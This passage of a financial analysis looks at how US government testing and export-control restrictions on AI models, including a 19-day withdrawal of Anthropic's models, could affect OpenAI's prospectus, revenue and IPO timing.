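OpenAI also has to explain the risk, which it can't remove, that the US government may delay or restrict its products. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's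 request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the result is a licensing system in practice.

This is hard to describe in a prospectus because the rules aren't public. The Information reported in early November that officials would not disclose details of the testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). OpenAI could tell investors what had happened to its own models, but not what would trigger the next restriction or how long it would last.

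A short restriction need not cost much. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. At its November pace, OpenAI would make about $2.6 billion in sales in that time, so losing a quarter of them would cost it $650 million. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the following quarter, and it listed less than five months after its models returned. OpenAI's sales also recovered strongly after the limited release of GPT-5.6. A longer ban on a new flagship model would do more damage, particularly if customers could switch to a rival that the government had already cleared.

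If the government withdrew an important model during the roadshow, OpenAI would have to update its prospectus and would probably postpone the sale. A 19-day delay would move a listing planned for 30 June to 19 July, which is after the first half of the year but early enough to still use the first-quarter accounts.
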